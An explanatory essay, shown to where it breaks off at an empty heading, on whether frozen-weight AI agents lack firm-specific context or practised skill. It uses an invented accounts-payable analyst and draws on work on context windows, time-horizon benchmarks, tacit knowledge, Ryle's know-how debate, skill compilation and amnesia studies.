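# Context and skill in on-the-job learning, and which of them limits AI agents with fixed weights

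## Learning on the job, for people and for AI agents

Learning on the job means improving by doing the work, as opposed to schooling beforehand. The improvement comes from gaining context and skill. Context is knowledge of a particular job's facts and conventions and of the preferences of the people in it. Skill is the ability to do a kind of task well, including unfamiliar cases. AI agents, which are AI models that act through software tools, now take on office work too, but they do not improve at it the way an employee does. Researchers and commentators disagree about how much that matters and whether the agents are short of context or of skill.

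Take an invented accounts-payable analyst at a company that makes kitchen fittings. Her department checks the bills that suppliers send and then pays them. By the end of week twelve she has gained eight things that she did not have on her first morning:

- She knows the supplier codes. The ledger has three entries for the same haulage firm, and only one of them is live.
- She knows the approval threshold. Any invoice above £5,000 needs a second signature.
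- She knows about the month-end freeze, the last two working days of the month, when nobody may post to the ledger.
- She knows that the packaging supplier invoices twice, once by email and once by post, with a different reference number each time.
- She knows that the finance director dislikes rounded figures and sends back any summary that contains them.
- She reconciles faster. Matching a supplier's statement against the ledger, line by line, took her a whole morning in week one and now takes forty minutes.
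- She has an eye for suspicious invoices. She will stop at one that a newcomer would pass, because the bank details are new and the amount sits just under the threshold.
- She has a sense of when to escalate: which oddities to settle with a phone call to the supplier, and which to take to her manager before anyone pays.

A colleague told her about the freeze in one sentence. The forty-minute reconciliation came after she had done about sixty of them.

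### The same desk with an AI agent

Suppose the company gives this work to an agent. The agent consists of a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, and ordinary software that lets the model open the inbox, query the ledger and draft payments. What the model can do comes from its weights, the billions of numbers inside it that turn an input into an output. During training, a program runs the model on an enormous body of text, and later on practice problems, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. The adjusting stops when the developer releases the model. A frozen-weight agent is one whose weights stay the same after deployment. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on memory in AI systems, none of the leading models can yet learn from use by changing its weights.

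Fixed weights can still store a lot of knowledge. On a set of graduate-level science questions where specialists with doctorates score around 70%, the leading models score above 90%. An agent built on such a model would presumably start at the accounts desk with more bookkeeping theory than the analyst has, but no information about the haulage firm's three codes, because its training data included no text about them.

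Providers leave the weights alone partly because of cost. Running one set of weights for many customers at once, in batches, saves money, and a provider would lose much of that saving if each customer's copy became different. Providers do release new models, often several a year, but the new weights come from the provider's training, not from twelve weeks at this desk.

Anything the agent needs to know about the company must therefore reach it as text in its context window. The window contains the text a model can read at once: its instructions, the conversation so far, documents someone has given it, the results of its ledger searches, and its own earlier output. Developers measure the window's size in tokens, which are chunks of text mostly a little shorter than a word. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book, and some models now have windows of more than a million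 tokens, or over 2,300 pages. The analyst could not hold even one supplier contract word for word in her head, so the agent can hold far more exact text than she can.

Nothing in the context window changes the weights. Suppose a manager warns the agent on Tuesday that the packaging supplier sends duplicate invoices. The agent catches the duplicates for the rest of that session, but on Wednesday it starts a new session with the same weights and no record of the warning. Unless someone repeats it, the agent may well pay the supplier twice. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories and can follow a conversation but forms no new lasting memories.

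The agent did learn, in a sense, between the manager's message on Tuesday and the end of the session. This was in-context learning, a change in a model's behaviour caused by what is in its context window, with no change to its weights. In-context learning can involve more than following instructions. If the manager pastes in a dozen old invoices with the cost centres the analyst charged them to, the agent can often work out the pattern and charge a thirteenth correctly without being told the rule. A few examples can also teach a model a writing style, a notation or the conventions of a codebase.

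It is less certain how far in-context learning can go. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* conjectures that it probably recombines abilities the model already has rather than building new ones. The essay also describes an experiment in which a model had to learn two languages with few written sources, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from text in its context window. The model's command of the first language dropped sharply once the second was introduced. In-context learning can therefore fail within a single session, at least in that setting.

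The usual remedy for the loss between sessions is external memory, text or code stored outside the model that the model can write and later read. On Tuesday evening the agent, or the software around it, saves a note that the packaging supplier sends every invoice twice under different reference numbers, so the agent should compare the purchase order numbers. On Wednesday the software puts that note into the context window before the agent opens the first invoice.

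External memory comes in several forms:

- Retrieval systems keep documents in a searchable store and copy the relevant passages into the context window when a question calls for them.
- The memory features in products such as Claude and ChatGPT summarise past conversations into a profile of the user and insert it at the start of each new one.
- Coding agents load a file of standing instructions every time they start, rather like the onboarding document a new employee gets, and some also load skill files, which are stored instructions for one type of task.

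In a long session, the context window can fill up before the work is done. The software then compacts the session by replacing the record of hours of work with a summary of a few thousand tokens that lists the main decisions, file changes and open tasks. The agent can no longer see anything the summary leaves out, though the underlying files may still be there to search. Some developers now train the model to manage its own context. Context-Folding, for example, trains an agent to branch off for a subtask and then keep only a short summary of it, which cuts the text it has to keep in context to about a tenth.

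All of these work through the context window. A note has no effect unless it is loaded, and a saved script is useful only if the agent is told it exists.

### Two questions about the analyst's gains

Which of the analyst's eight gains does a frozen-weight agent lack? And which of them can a stored record supply?

Whether the agent lacks something and whether a written record could supply it are separate questions. The agent certainly lacks the supplier codes, and a one-page list would supply them. It may not lack fast reconciliation, since a model can match a statement against a ledger much faster than the analyst can, and then a record would have nothing to add. It is less clear whether the agent lacks her sense of when to escalate. It may have learned enough of this in training, it may need only a few facts about who cares about what in this company, or it may lack something the analyst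 could not write down even if she tried. The same uncertainty applies to her eye for suspicious invoices.

### How long a task agents can complete

The two questions matter most for tasks that last weeks, because the agent has to learn facts and improve over many sessions connected only by a record. Agents are nearing that length, at least on tests, where the latest figure, from November 2026, is about one working week.

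The figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives people and models the same software tasks and measures each task's length by how long the people take. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it gets right half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces this number from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By then the strongest models were solving some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR added much longer ones and published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks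 that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace held, it would reach a month of work in a little over seven months.

The one-week figure is rough. METR's own range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. It found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Applied to a 40-hour week, that factor gives a range of about 17 to 92 hours. Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult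 for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A task's length also depends on who does it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer with little or no context. The tasks are self-contained, while most real work draws on things the staff already know. At the accounts desk, the comparison would be with the analyst in her first week, on tasks where knowing supplier codes and a director's tastes would hardly help her.

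The figures are much lower on companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026 the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a stricter 80% success rate and finds that agents reach it on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Projections from benchmark scores at the same success rate are 33 and 41 times longer. That comparison rests partly on Naam's own adjustment and on an estimate of what METR's test would show, so the direction of the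 gap is more reliable than the exact multiples. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports similarly weak results at the research institute Epoch AI, which gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Models also do worse where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR's November tests included work that calls for judgment, the part of skill used to weigh a case and choose when no stated rule settles it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

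When an agent fails at a company's own task, these success rates do not show whether it did not know the company's conventions or could not do that kind of task.

### The dispute over continual learning

The question of what agents lack became prominent in 2025, as a dispute over "continual learning". In machine-learning research, the phrase means a system's ability to keep learning from new experience after its first training without losing what it already knew. The definition includes keeping earlier knowledge because a neural network that trains on one task after another tends to overwrite what it learned from earlier ones, a failure researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

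The phrase "continual learning" reached a wider public in June 2025 through the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) called it a huge bottleneck to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any work people can), arguing that models do not get better with practice as employees do. The opposing view is that larger context windows, better retrieval and stronger models will be enough for practical purposes, without changing the weights after release.

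Researchers do not always mean the same thing by "continual learning". For some, it must end in a weight update, which is further training that changes the model's parameters after deployment or between tasks. Others use the term more broadly to include an accounting agent with fixed weights that makes fewer mistakes in week twelve than in week one because its notes have improved.

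## Context: facts, conventions and preferences

Five of the analyst's eight gains are context, and each is a fact, a convention or a preference. The other three (reconciling quickly, spotting suspicious invoices and judging when to escalate) are mainly skill, though they depend on context too. For example, an invoice for £4,950 looks suspicious only to someone who knows that the threshold is £5,000.

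| What the analyst knows | Part of context | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Only one of the haulage firm's three ledger entries is live | Fact | Anyone with access to the ledger |
| The packaging supplier sends every invoice twice | Fact | The supplier, or anyone who compares old invoices |
| Invoices above £5,000 need a second signature | Convention | The finance manager |
| Nobody posts in the last two working days of the month | Convention | The finance manager |
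| The finance director dislikes rounded figures | Preference | The director |

A fact is true or false whatever people in the office think. A convention holds because people follow it. The company could have set the threshold at £3,000, and the finance manager could change it next week with one email. A preference belongs to a person, so if the company hires a new finance director, what the analyst knows about rounded figures may immediately stop being useful, and she will not be able to tell this from the ledger.

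### Knowing who knows what

The analyst also learned whom to ask, which the list of eight leaves out. By week twelve she knows that the warehouse supervisor remembers which deliveries arrived short, and that a man in purchasing can explain any change in a contract price, so she does not need to learn these details herself.

In what psychologists call transactive memory, the members of a group each remember different things, and each knows roughly what the others remember. The idea began with research on couples. Wegner (1995) compared such a group to a network of computers and described three processes that keep it working. Members update their directory of who knows what, assign new information to someone, and plan how to find an item when they need it.

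Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and some individually. A week later everyone worked in groups of three, first recalling the procedure and then building a radio. People who had trained in groups kept the same partners, and the others got new ones. Groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. After analyzing videotapes of the sessions, the researchers attributed most of the advantage to transactive memory. What the members had learned about one another would have been of little use in a different group.

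This was a small laboratory task, but Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, report that later laboratory and field research has consistently found the same positive relationship. However, some emergency-response groups, whose members come and go, coordinate well without a developed transactive memory.

Lewis and Herndon also object to the common definition of transactive memory as a shared understanding of who knows what. They argue that the group's members must also know different things and keep passing information to one another. A staff directory would therefore give a newcomer at the accounts desk only part of the department's transactive memory, because the warehouse supervisor still has to remember the short deliveries and answer the phone. The analyst's knowledge of whom to ask is context, a fourth kind alongside facts, conventions and preferences, while the rest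 of the transactive memory belongs to the group rather than to any one worker.

A group's memory of who knows what can also go out of date. In an experiment that Lewis and Herndon describe, groups that had developed this transactive memory had one member replaced. They tended to keep using the old division of knowledge, which made them do worse at an assembly task. Groups that the researchers coached to think about who now knew what did not have this problem, and they outperformed groups whose membership had not changed.

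### Context and knowledge of an occupation

In her twelve weeks the analyst also learned how value added tax applies to imported hinges. This is occupational knowledge, since any company that imports goods could use it, and a language model's training data probably covered it. Economists make this distinction within human capital, the knowledge and abilities that make a worker productive. Since Gary Becker's work in the 1960s, they have divided it into general human capital, which makes a worker more productive at many firms, and firm-specific human capital, which does so only at the current one.

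Context is firm-specific knowledge. Lazear (2003), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, gives economists' usual examples: knowing where the restrooms are, who does what and whom to approach, and how to use equipment or methods that no other firm has. He argues that these cannot amount to much. An academic economist learns some useful things about a particular university, but learns far more general economics there from seminars and colleagues. Lazear thinks the same is true of virtually every job.

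Many studies have found that an extra year with the same employer raises a worker's pay by nearly as much as an extra year of work in general. If firm-specific knowledge is so slight, it is hard to explain why people lose so much pay when they change employers.

Lazear's answer is that firms want ordinary skills in unusual proportions. He knew of a small Silicon Valley start-up that made tax software, whose managers needed to know some tax law, economics and Java programming. Many firms use each of these skills, but hardly any use all three in those proportions. The published *Firm-Specific Human Capital* (2009) uses programming, economics and accounting as the example.

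The model behind this is short. A worker has amounts A and B of two general skills, and firm i values them at

y = λᵢA + (1 − λᵢ)B,

where λᵢ is the weight the firm puts on skill A. Take a worker with A = 8 and B = 2 at a firm with a weight of 0.8. She is worth 6.8 there. At a firm that weights the two skills equally she is worth 5. She has forgotten nothing, and both her skills are in general use, but the move costs her 1.8.

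In Lazear's simulations, this mechanism could make the effect of staying with one employer almost 90% as large as the effect of general experience, but this took strong assumptions: each firm wanted only one of the two skills, and workers had a 90% chance of staying. When firms' weights on the skills were spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the same chance of staying, the figure was about 30%. Lazear also cites studies that suggest the effect is smaller than it looked, because the benefit of staying with one firm shrinks or vanishes once the researchers account for the worker's occupation and industry.

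A fall in pay after a move is poor evidence that a worker has left valuable context behind, because her new employer may value her mix of skills less. Lazear proposes a way to tell the two explanations apart. If the mix of skills explains the fall, a worker with many employers nearby should lose less by moving, because she is more likely to find one that wants her mix. Having more employers nearby would not make her knowledge of who does what at her old firm any more useful.

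Context can still be essential to the work, even if it is a small share of what someone learns on the job. In Lazear's model, a worker who lacks one skill loses only the part of her value that came from it. But a missing supplier code can stop a payment altogether, however much bookkeeping she knows.

### Why people do not write it down

Most offices keep some context in manuals and much more of it in people's heads. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) treats this largely as a matter of what it costs to codify knowledge, which means putting it into a record that other people can use. The paper argues that economists had become too quick to label any knowledge without such a record "tacit", meaning that people know it but do not or cannot state it.

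Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, sets out a scheme by Cowan and colleagues. Some knowledge is already on record, and some is impossible to put into words, which Cowan and colleagues set aside as "not very interesting". They concentrate on knowledge that people could state but do not. Sometimes a record exists, but everyone knows it by heart and has stopped opening it, so a visitor wrongly concludes that nobody ever wrote it. The £5,000 threshold may well be on page 14 of a finance manual from six years ago. In other cases there is no record because nobody has ever disagreed. When everyone in the department already observes the month-end freeze, no dispute prompts anyone to write the rule down, so the most firmly settled rules may be missing from the manual a newcomer reads.

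Whether to write something down depends on how much work it takes and how much it saves. It takes a lot of work when people must first agree on terms, for example if purchasing and finance mean different things by "urgent", but little when the vocabulary already exists. Cowan and colleagues expect writing knowledge down to be most worthwhile when someone needs to transfer it, combine it with other knowledge, describe it, memorise it or adapt it.

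An AI agent changes this calculation. Suppose a note takes ten minutes to write and saves a newcomer an hour. If analysts stay for five years, the note saves an hour every five years, and the person who wrote it doesn't benefit. An agent with fixed weights starts every session as a newcomer, so the same note could be useful in every session.

Kimble doubts that cost settles the matter. When Xerox tried to record how its work was done, it captured the official version and missed what staff did in practice, which later proved vital. A record also needs readers who can interpret it, and if they need a second record to interpret the first, they may need a third to interpret the second, and so on. The interpretation problem seems less serious for context than for skill. "Compare the purchase order numbers" is enough for any reader who knows what a purchase order is, as both a trained bookkeeper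 and a language model do. The Xerox problem applies fully to context, because the person who writes the manual may not know what people actually do.

An expert may also have reasons other than effort for not telling a learner something that could be told. The sociologist Harry Collins, who studied how scientists pass on techniques, lists several in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000). The expert may be keeping a trick of the trade secret, or a journal may have had no room for it. The two may be attending to different things, so the expert does not realise what the learner needs to be told and the learner does not know what to ask. The expert may be able to point to the thing but not describe it, or may do it by habit without realising that it matters. Ten years later, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins grouped these cases together as relational tacit knowledge,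 meaning things people could describe if somebody made the effort.

His example is a measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. A Moscow group had reported very high values for about twenty years, but no Western laboratory matched them until 1999, when a team in Glasgow did so while working alongside a Russian colleague. The Glasgow team had been pumping air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before each run. By watching the Russian, they learned that half that time was enough for exploratory runs, a detail that published reports seldom include. They also learned to hang the crystal on a very short thread. A published diagram had shown the short thread, but a reader could easily have taken the drawing for a rough sketch.

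Those are points of technique and would help in any laboratory. The same story also contains a failure of context. The Russian had left a piece of sapphire in Glasgow and told the team that it would give a high reading. The team spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending it and never got one. When they wrote to him, he checked the laboratory notebooks in Moscow, which already showed that this piece was not as good as he had said.

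### Unwritten and unwritable

Unwritten knowledge is knowledge that somebody could record but nobody has, whereas even a carefully written record doesn't pass on unwritable knowledge. The usual example of unwritable knowledge is how to ride a bicycle, and this kind of knowledge is mainly skill.

Whether a fact is in effect unwritten depends partly on who needs it. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, points out that secrets and the like are tacit only in relation to particular circumstances and relationships. The month-end freeze may be on a poster in the finance office and still be unknown to a supplier who wants to be paid on the 30th. Broad labels can hide why knowledge is tacit. Ducatel (1998), in *Learning and skills in the Knowledge Economy*, reports a common classification that treats know-who and know-how as mainly tacit and know-what as mainly codified. Yet the analyst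 could write down in fifteen minutes whom she phones about what. Her know-who is tacit because nobody has asked her for it, whereas a page of instructions might not pass on her know-how at all.

Most context seems to be unwritten but possible to write down. The definition does not guarantee this, since it is based only on what the knowledge is about. Some context is harder to write down than a supplier code.

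#### A convention everyone follows and no one can state

In *Troubling the Tacit*, Amidon (2022) describes filming a fire crew as they searched a building for victims in a training exercise. On the film, the crew kept stopping for 5 to 30 seconds at a time. When Amidon showed them the film without sound, they could not explain the pauses and remembered moving without a break. Amidon then matched the sound to the picture and found that they had stopped each time their commander came on the radio. Once they knew this, the crew explained that they could not hear the radio over the noise of their own movement.

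A useful record of this convention would include what sets off the pause, what the crew does and why. A reader who knows the reason can tell when the rule no longer applies, for instance if the crew gets better headsets. The crew could not have written this record alone, and neither could Amidon, who had the recording but not the reason. Similarly, the accounts department might always pay a certain joiner on a Friday without anyone there knowing why. Someone who compared two years of payment dates could write down the pattern, but the person who knew the reason might have retired.

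Part of what the crew did would be harder to record. They also inferred from the radio call that the commander meant to replace them with a fresh team, an inference that draws on judgment as well as on a rule about pausing.

#### A client who recognises good work only on seeing it

Preferences go unstated for several reasons. The finance director may know that they dislike rounded figures but never have mentioned it, in which case one question is enough to find out. The director may accept one monthly summary and reject another without being able to say why. Or the director may have no preference until they compare two versions, and form one by choosing between them.

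If the director can choose but not explain, the record has to hold examples of summaries the director returned and summaries the director did not, with any remarks made at the time. The analyst could compile it, but only after several rounds. Collins doubts that words, diagrams or photographs can replace pointing at the thing itself. The record can include the summaries themselves because they are documents, but it could not include the feel of a cupboard hinge for a buyer who judges hinges that way. Even with a good record, the reader must infer from ten summaries what the director will think of the eleventh, and that depends on the reader's ability as well as on the record.

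Nobody can record a preference that does not exist yet. A note can at most give advice on procedure, such as showing the director two rough versions early in the month.

#### A fact that changes weekly

Suppose the haulage firm adds a fuel surcharge that it changes every Monday. This week's figure is easy to write down, but it will be wrong by next week. Kimble, drawing on Cowan and colleagues and other economists, notes that the cost of a record includes keeping it up to date, and that investing in one is more worthwhile where things are stable.

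A better record omits the figure and says that the surcharge changes on Mondays, where the haulage firm publishes it, and that whoever approves the invoice should look it up first. That note might stay accurate for years. If the record has to include the figure, whoever changes the surcharge or first hears of the change should write it down with a date. Without the date, a reader can't tell whether the figure is current and may trust an old one, much as the groups in the assembly experiment went on trusting an old idea of who knew what.

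### Noticing that something is missing

Someone can make these records only after realising that there is something to record. Collins's learner who does not know the right questions has this difficulty, and the expert may not be able to help by trying harder, because the expert does not know what the learner lacks.

People often notice a gap because something breaks an expectation. The analyst knew from general bookkeeping that one order normally produces one invoice for the full amount. When a second invoice arrived for the same order, with a different reference number, she had a reason to phone the supplier. Someone without that expectation would have seen two ordinary invoices and paid both.

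Other gaps give no such sign. A blank summary template, for example, does not show that the finance director dislikes rounded figures. An experienced newcomer deals with this by routinely asking, in the first week, who signs what, when the deadlines fall and what the last person in the job got wrong. Lewis and Herndon cite laboratory research on teams in a command-and-control task, in which asking other members about their roles and describing one's own were associated with stronger transactive memory. It is unclear from this association whether the asking built the shared memory.

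The ability to notice and ask is a skill rather than context, because the analyst will take it to her next employer, where the codes, the freeze and the director will all be different. An agent needs it too, even if the company provides a complete file on the first day, because a supplier who is not in the file may send an invoice the next day. If the agent pays a duplicate invoice without noticing anything odd, it won't ask a question or save a note, so it will learn nothing from the mistake.

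## Skill: procedure and judgment gained by practice

The analyst's skill at reconciling is mostly procedure, a sequence of steps that becomes quick and reliable with repetition. Spotting suspicious invoices and knowing when to escalate depend more on judgment. She could describe all three skills to her successor, who would probably still be slow and approve the bad invoice.

### Knowing how and knowing that

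The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave this problem its usual name in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1946). He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and still plays badly. He may fail to think of the right maxim at the right moment, to see that it fits the position, or to see how to act on it.

Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. He was attacking a view he called intellectualist, on which acting intelligently means first considering a true statement and then acting on it. His main argument is a regress, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, one common reconstruction has these premises:

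1. Whoever does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing that some proposition is true. (This is the intellectualist claim.)
3. To use their knowledge of a proposition, a person must first consider the proposition.
4. Considering a proposition is itself something a person does.

Suppose the analyst matches a payment to an invoice. She uses her knowledge of how to match them, which on the intellectualist claim is knowledge of a proposition, perhaps that the order numbers should agree. She must consider that proposition before she can use it. But considering it is also something she does, so she must know how to do that, which means knowing another proposition that she must consider first, and so on without end. She could therefore never match the payment. Since people do match payments to invoices, at least one premise is false, and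 Ryle rejected the intellectualist claim.

Ryle took another version of the argument from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this and still doesn't see. The teacher could keep adding statements forever without helping, because the pupil lacks an ability, not a piece of information. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, applies the point to instruction manuals, where it resembles Kimble's worry about records that need further records to interpret them. A manual's reader must already know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver.

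Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the intellectualist claim in *Knowing How* (2001). They built on Carl Ginet's earlier reply to Ryle, which pointed out that someone leaving a room can turn the knob and push the door without forming any thought about doors, so people can use what they know without considering it. Stanley and Williamson also argued that only intentional actions require know-how. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who falls over does not. Considering a proposition need not be intentional, so it need not require know-how, and Ryle's regress stops.

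Ryle's defenders have revived the regress argument by basing it on intelligence instead of intention. The right rule may occur to a good analyst without her deciding to think of it, yet its occurring to her at that moment is part of what makes her good. If that also takes know-how, and know-how is just more knowledge of propositions, the regress begins again. Stanley replies that Ryle would then have the same problem, since using know-how would presumably take further know-how. Philosophers still disagree about whether any version of the argument works.

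Stanley and Williamson base their positive case on grammar. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" means that she knows a true answer to the question of where to find one. Similarly, they read "Mary knows how to make pasta" as meaning that, for at least one method, Mary knows that it is a way for her to make pasta.

The obvious objection is that someone can know such an answer and still be unable to do the thing. If a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too," the pupil then knows it but would still sink. Stanley and Williamson reply that the pupil knows the proposition by observation, whereas a swimmer knows it under a "practical mode of presentation", a way of thinking about the method that is tied to doing it. Critics find this idea obscure, and some suspect that it brings back know-how under another name.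 Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that it cannot solve the problem. Noë (2005) argues in *Against intellectualism* that Stanley and Williamson's whole case offers no reason to take their proposal seriously.

### What each view implies for writing a skill down

Ryle held that it is always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed, and that people who can fish or cook can extract principles from what they do, as Izaak Walton did for angling and Mrs Beeton for cookery. But he thought such principles helped only people who were still learning, and called them "banisters for toddlers". He thought learners also need exercises, with someone to correct them, and that no collection of principles is equivalent to the skill. On his view, the analyst could write an accurate and useful guide to reconciling statements, but her successor would still have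 to practise.

Stanley and Williamson argue that a skill is knowledge of a truth, but their defenders do not promise that a writer can convey that truth in words. They point out that what a witness to a murder knows is a fact, yet the jury does not get the same knowledge just by hearing about it. Practical knowledge may be similar. Stanley gives the example of a punch-drunk boxer who can only act out his technique and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." His statement is true, but someone reading a transcript of it would learn nothing about boxing.

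So both sides expect a written page to leave some readers unable to do the task, though both accept that manuals sometimes work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the example of a man who knows almost nothing about light fittings but learns how to change a bulb by reading correct instructions. He could already climb a ladder and twist something with his hand, so the instructions only had to put those actions in order. The swimming pupil has no such movements to combine.

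The philosopher Carlotta Pavese's account of practical knowledge helps explain the difference. She compares this knowledge to a computer program, which breaks a task down into the smallest operations that a particular machine can already carry out. By extension, written instructions can pass on a skill only to a reader who can already carry out each step. A school leaver told to explain any difference between a statement and the ledger would first need to know what counts as an explanation.

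### From stated rules to compiled procedures

Anderson (1982) proposed in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* that a learner begins with facts about the task and gradually turns them into procedures. His theory, called ACT, distinguishes declarative memory, which holds facts and events that a person can recall and state, from procedural memory, which holds abilities that show only when the person uses them. Anderson represented procedures as productions, which are rules of the form "if the situation is this, then do that".

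The analyst's reconciliations can show how the theory works. On her first morning a colleague gives her instructions: find each line's order number in the ledger, compare the two amounts, and look for a credit note if the supplier's figure is higher. She stores these as facts. She has no productions for reconciling yet, so she relies on general ones that work for almost any task:

- If I have an instruction for this situation, then recall it.
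- If I have recalled an instruction, then carry it out.

This is the declarative stage. According to Hambrick's (1998) summary of Anderson's paper, learners at this stage make frequent errors, talk themselves through the task and have to keep rehearsing the facts, which takes up working memory (the small amount a person can hold in mind at once). The analyst mutters "order number, amount, credit note" and loses her place whenever the phone rings.

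Anderson called the next process knowledge compilation, and it has two parts. Proceduralization builds the fact into the rule, so she no longer has to recall it. Instead of using general rules for looking up and following an instruction, she uses a specific one: if a line has an order number, then find that number in the ledger. Composition merges rules that regularly follow one another, so finding the entry and comparing the amounts become a single step. ACT-R, the later version of the theory, does both in one operation called production compilation, which joins two successive rules and removes the memory retrieval between them.

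The new rules then go through a period of tuning. Some become more general. After learning to look for credit notes on one supplier's statement, she begins to look for them on every supplier's statement. Others become narrower. She stops treating every small difference as a rounding error, because small differences on foreign invoices usually come from the exchange rate. Rules that keep working also grow stronger and apply faster.

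The theory therefore explains both why she is faster and why she has attention to spare. By the sixtieth statement she no longer has to hold the instructions in mind, so while matching a supplier's invoices she can notice that the supplier has changed its bank details.

The theory also implies that compiled knowledge is narrower than the facts it came from. In *The Role of Examples and Rules in the Acquisition of a Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997), participants memorised eight examples, each illustrating a different rule, and practised extending the rules to new examples for four or five days. The rules could be used equally well in both directions, but participants became better at using them in the direction they had practised. Similarly, an analyst who has always matched the statement against the ledger by starting from the statement may be slow when an auditor asks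 her to start from the ledger, even though her colleague's instruction to match the two applies in both directions.

Psychologists have long described the gain in speed with a power law. If the first attempt takes T₁ minutes, then the Nth attempt takes

T(N) = T₁ × N^(−c),

where c measures how steeply the time falls. If the analyst's first reconciliation took 240 minutes and her sixtieth took 40, c is about 0.44. The formula then puts her tenth at 87 minutes, so she gained two and a half hours over the first ten and only 47 minutes over the next fifty. Another sixty statements would save her about eleven minutes each time. Anderson explained the curve by the strengthening of rules and by improvements in the method itself. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000), in *The Power Law Repealed*, argued that individual learners follow an exponential curve and that a power law appears when researchers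 average many people together. Either way, most of the gain in speed comes early.

### Patients who learned without remembering

Anderson's learner starts by storing facts. Studies of people with amnesia suggest that skill can grow even if the facts do not last.

The best-known amnesia patient, H.M., had the hippocampus and nearby tissue removed from both sides of his brain to relieve severe epilepsy. Afterwards he could not form new memories of facts or events, though his language was normal and his intelligence above average. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand and the paper only in a mirror, which most people find very hard at first. According to *The Nature of Amnesia*, his errors fell over three days, although he did not consciously remember doing the test.

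Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) tested mirror tracing in amnesic patients, people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy volunteers. Both groups of patients remembered little of the sessions but learned the task as well as the volunteers, and their skill carried over normally to a different pattern. H.M. still had the skill a year later. In *Sensorimotor skill learning in amnesia* (Tranel, Damasio and colleagues), all 28 amnesic patients learned normally at rotor pursuit, which involves keeping a pointer on a moving target.

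Neal Cohen and Larry Squire (1980) tested a skill that depends less on hand movements. Their patients with amnesia practised reading mirror-reversed words and improved at the same rate as people without amnesia. They kept the skill for at least three months, despite remembering little about the words or the sessions. Cohen and Squire used Ryle's distinction in the title of their paper and argued that amnesia spares knowledge of procedures but damages declarative memory.

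*Long-Term Retention of Computer Learning by Patients with Memory Disorders* (Glisky and Schacter, 1988) is the closest of these studies to office work. Earlier research had shown that patients with memory disorders from head injuries could learn to operate a microcomputer. Glisky and Schacter found that patients whose amnesia had other causes could too, and that patients retained what they learned for up to nine months.

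These results are good evidence that the brain stores facts and procedures in at least partly separate systems. But at the start of each session somebody had to tell H.M. what the task was before he could begin, so his skill may have drawn on both kinds of memory. That is a reason to doubt the conclusion some philosophers draw from these results, that Ryle was right and know-how is not knowledge of facts. None of the studies tested judgment, so they do not show that a patient with H.M.'s injury could learn when to escalate an invoice.

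*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compared AI models to patients with this kind of amnesia. Like H.M., the agent at the accounts desk can read notes but needs somebody to tell it the task each morning. It is worse off in one respect, because H.M. got better at tracing from one day to the next, whereas the agent's weights are the same after sixty reconciliations as they were before the first.

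### Knowing more than one can tell

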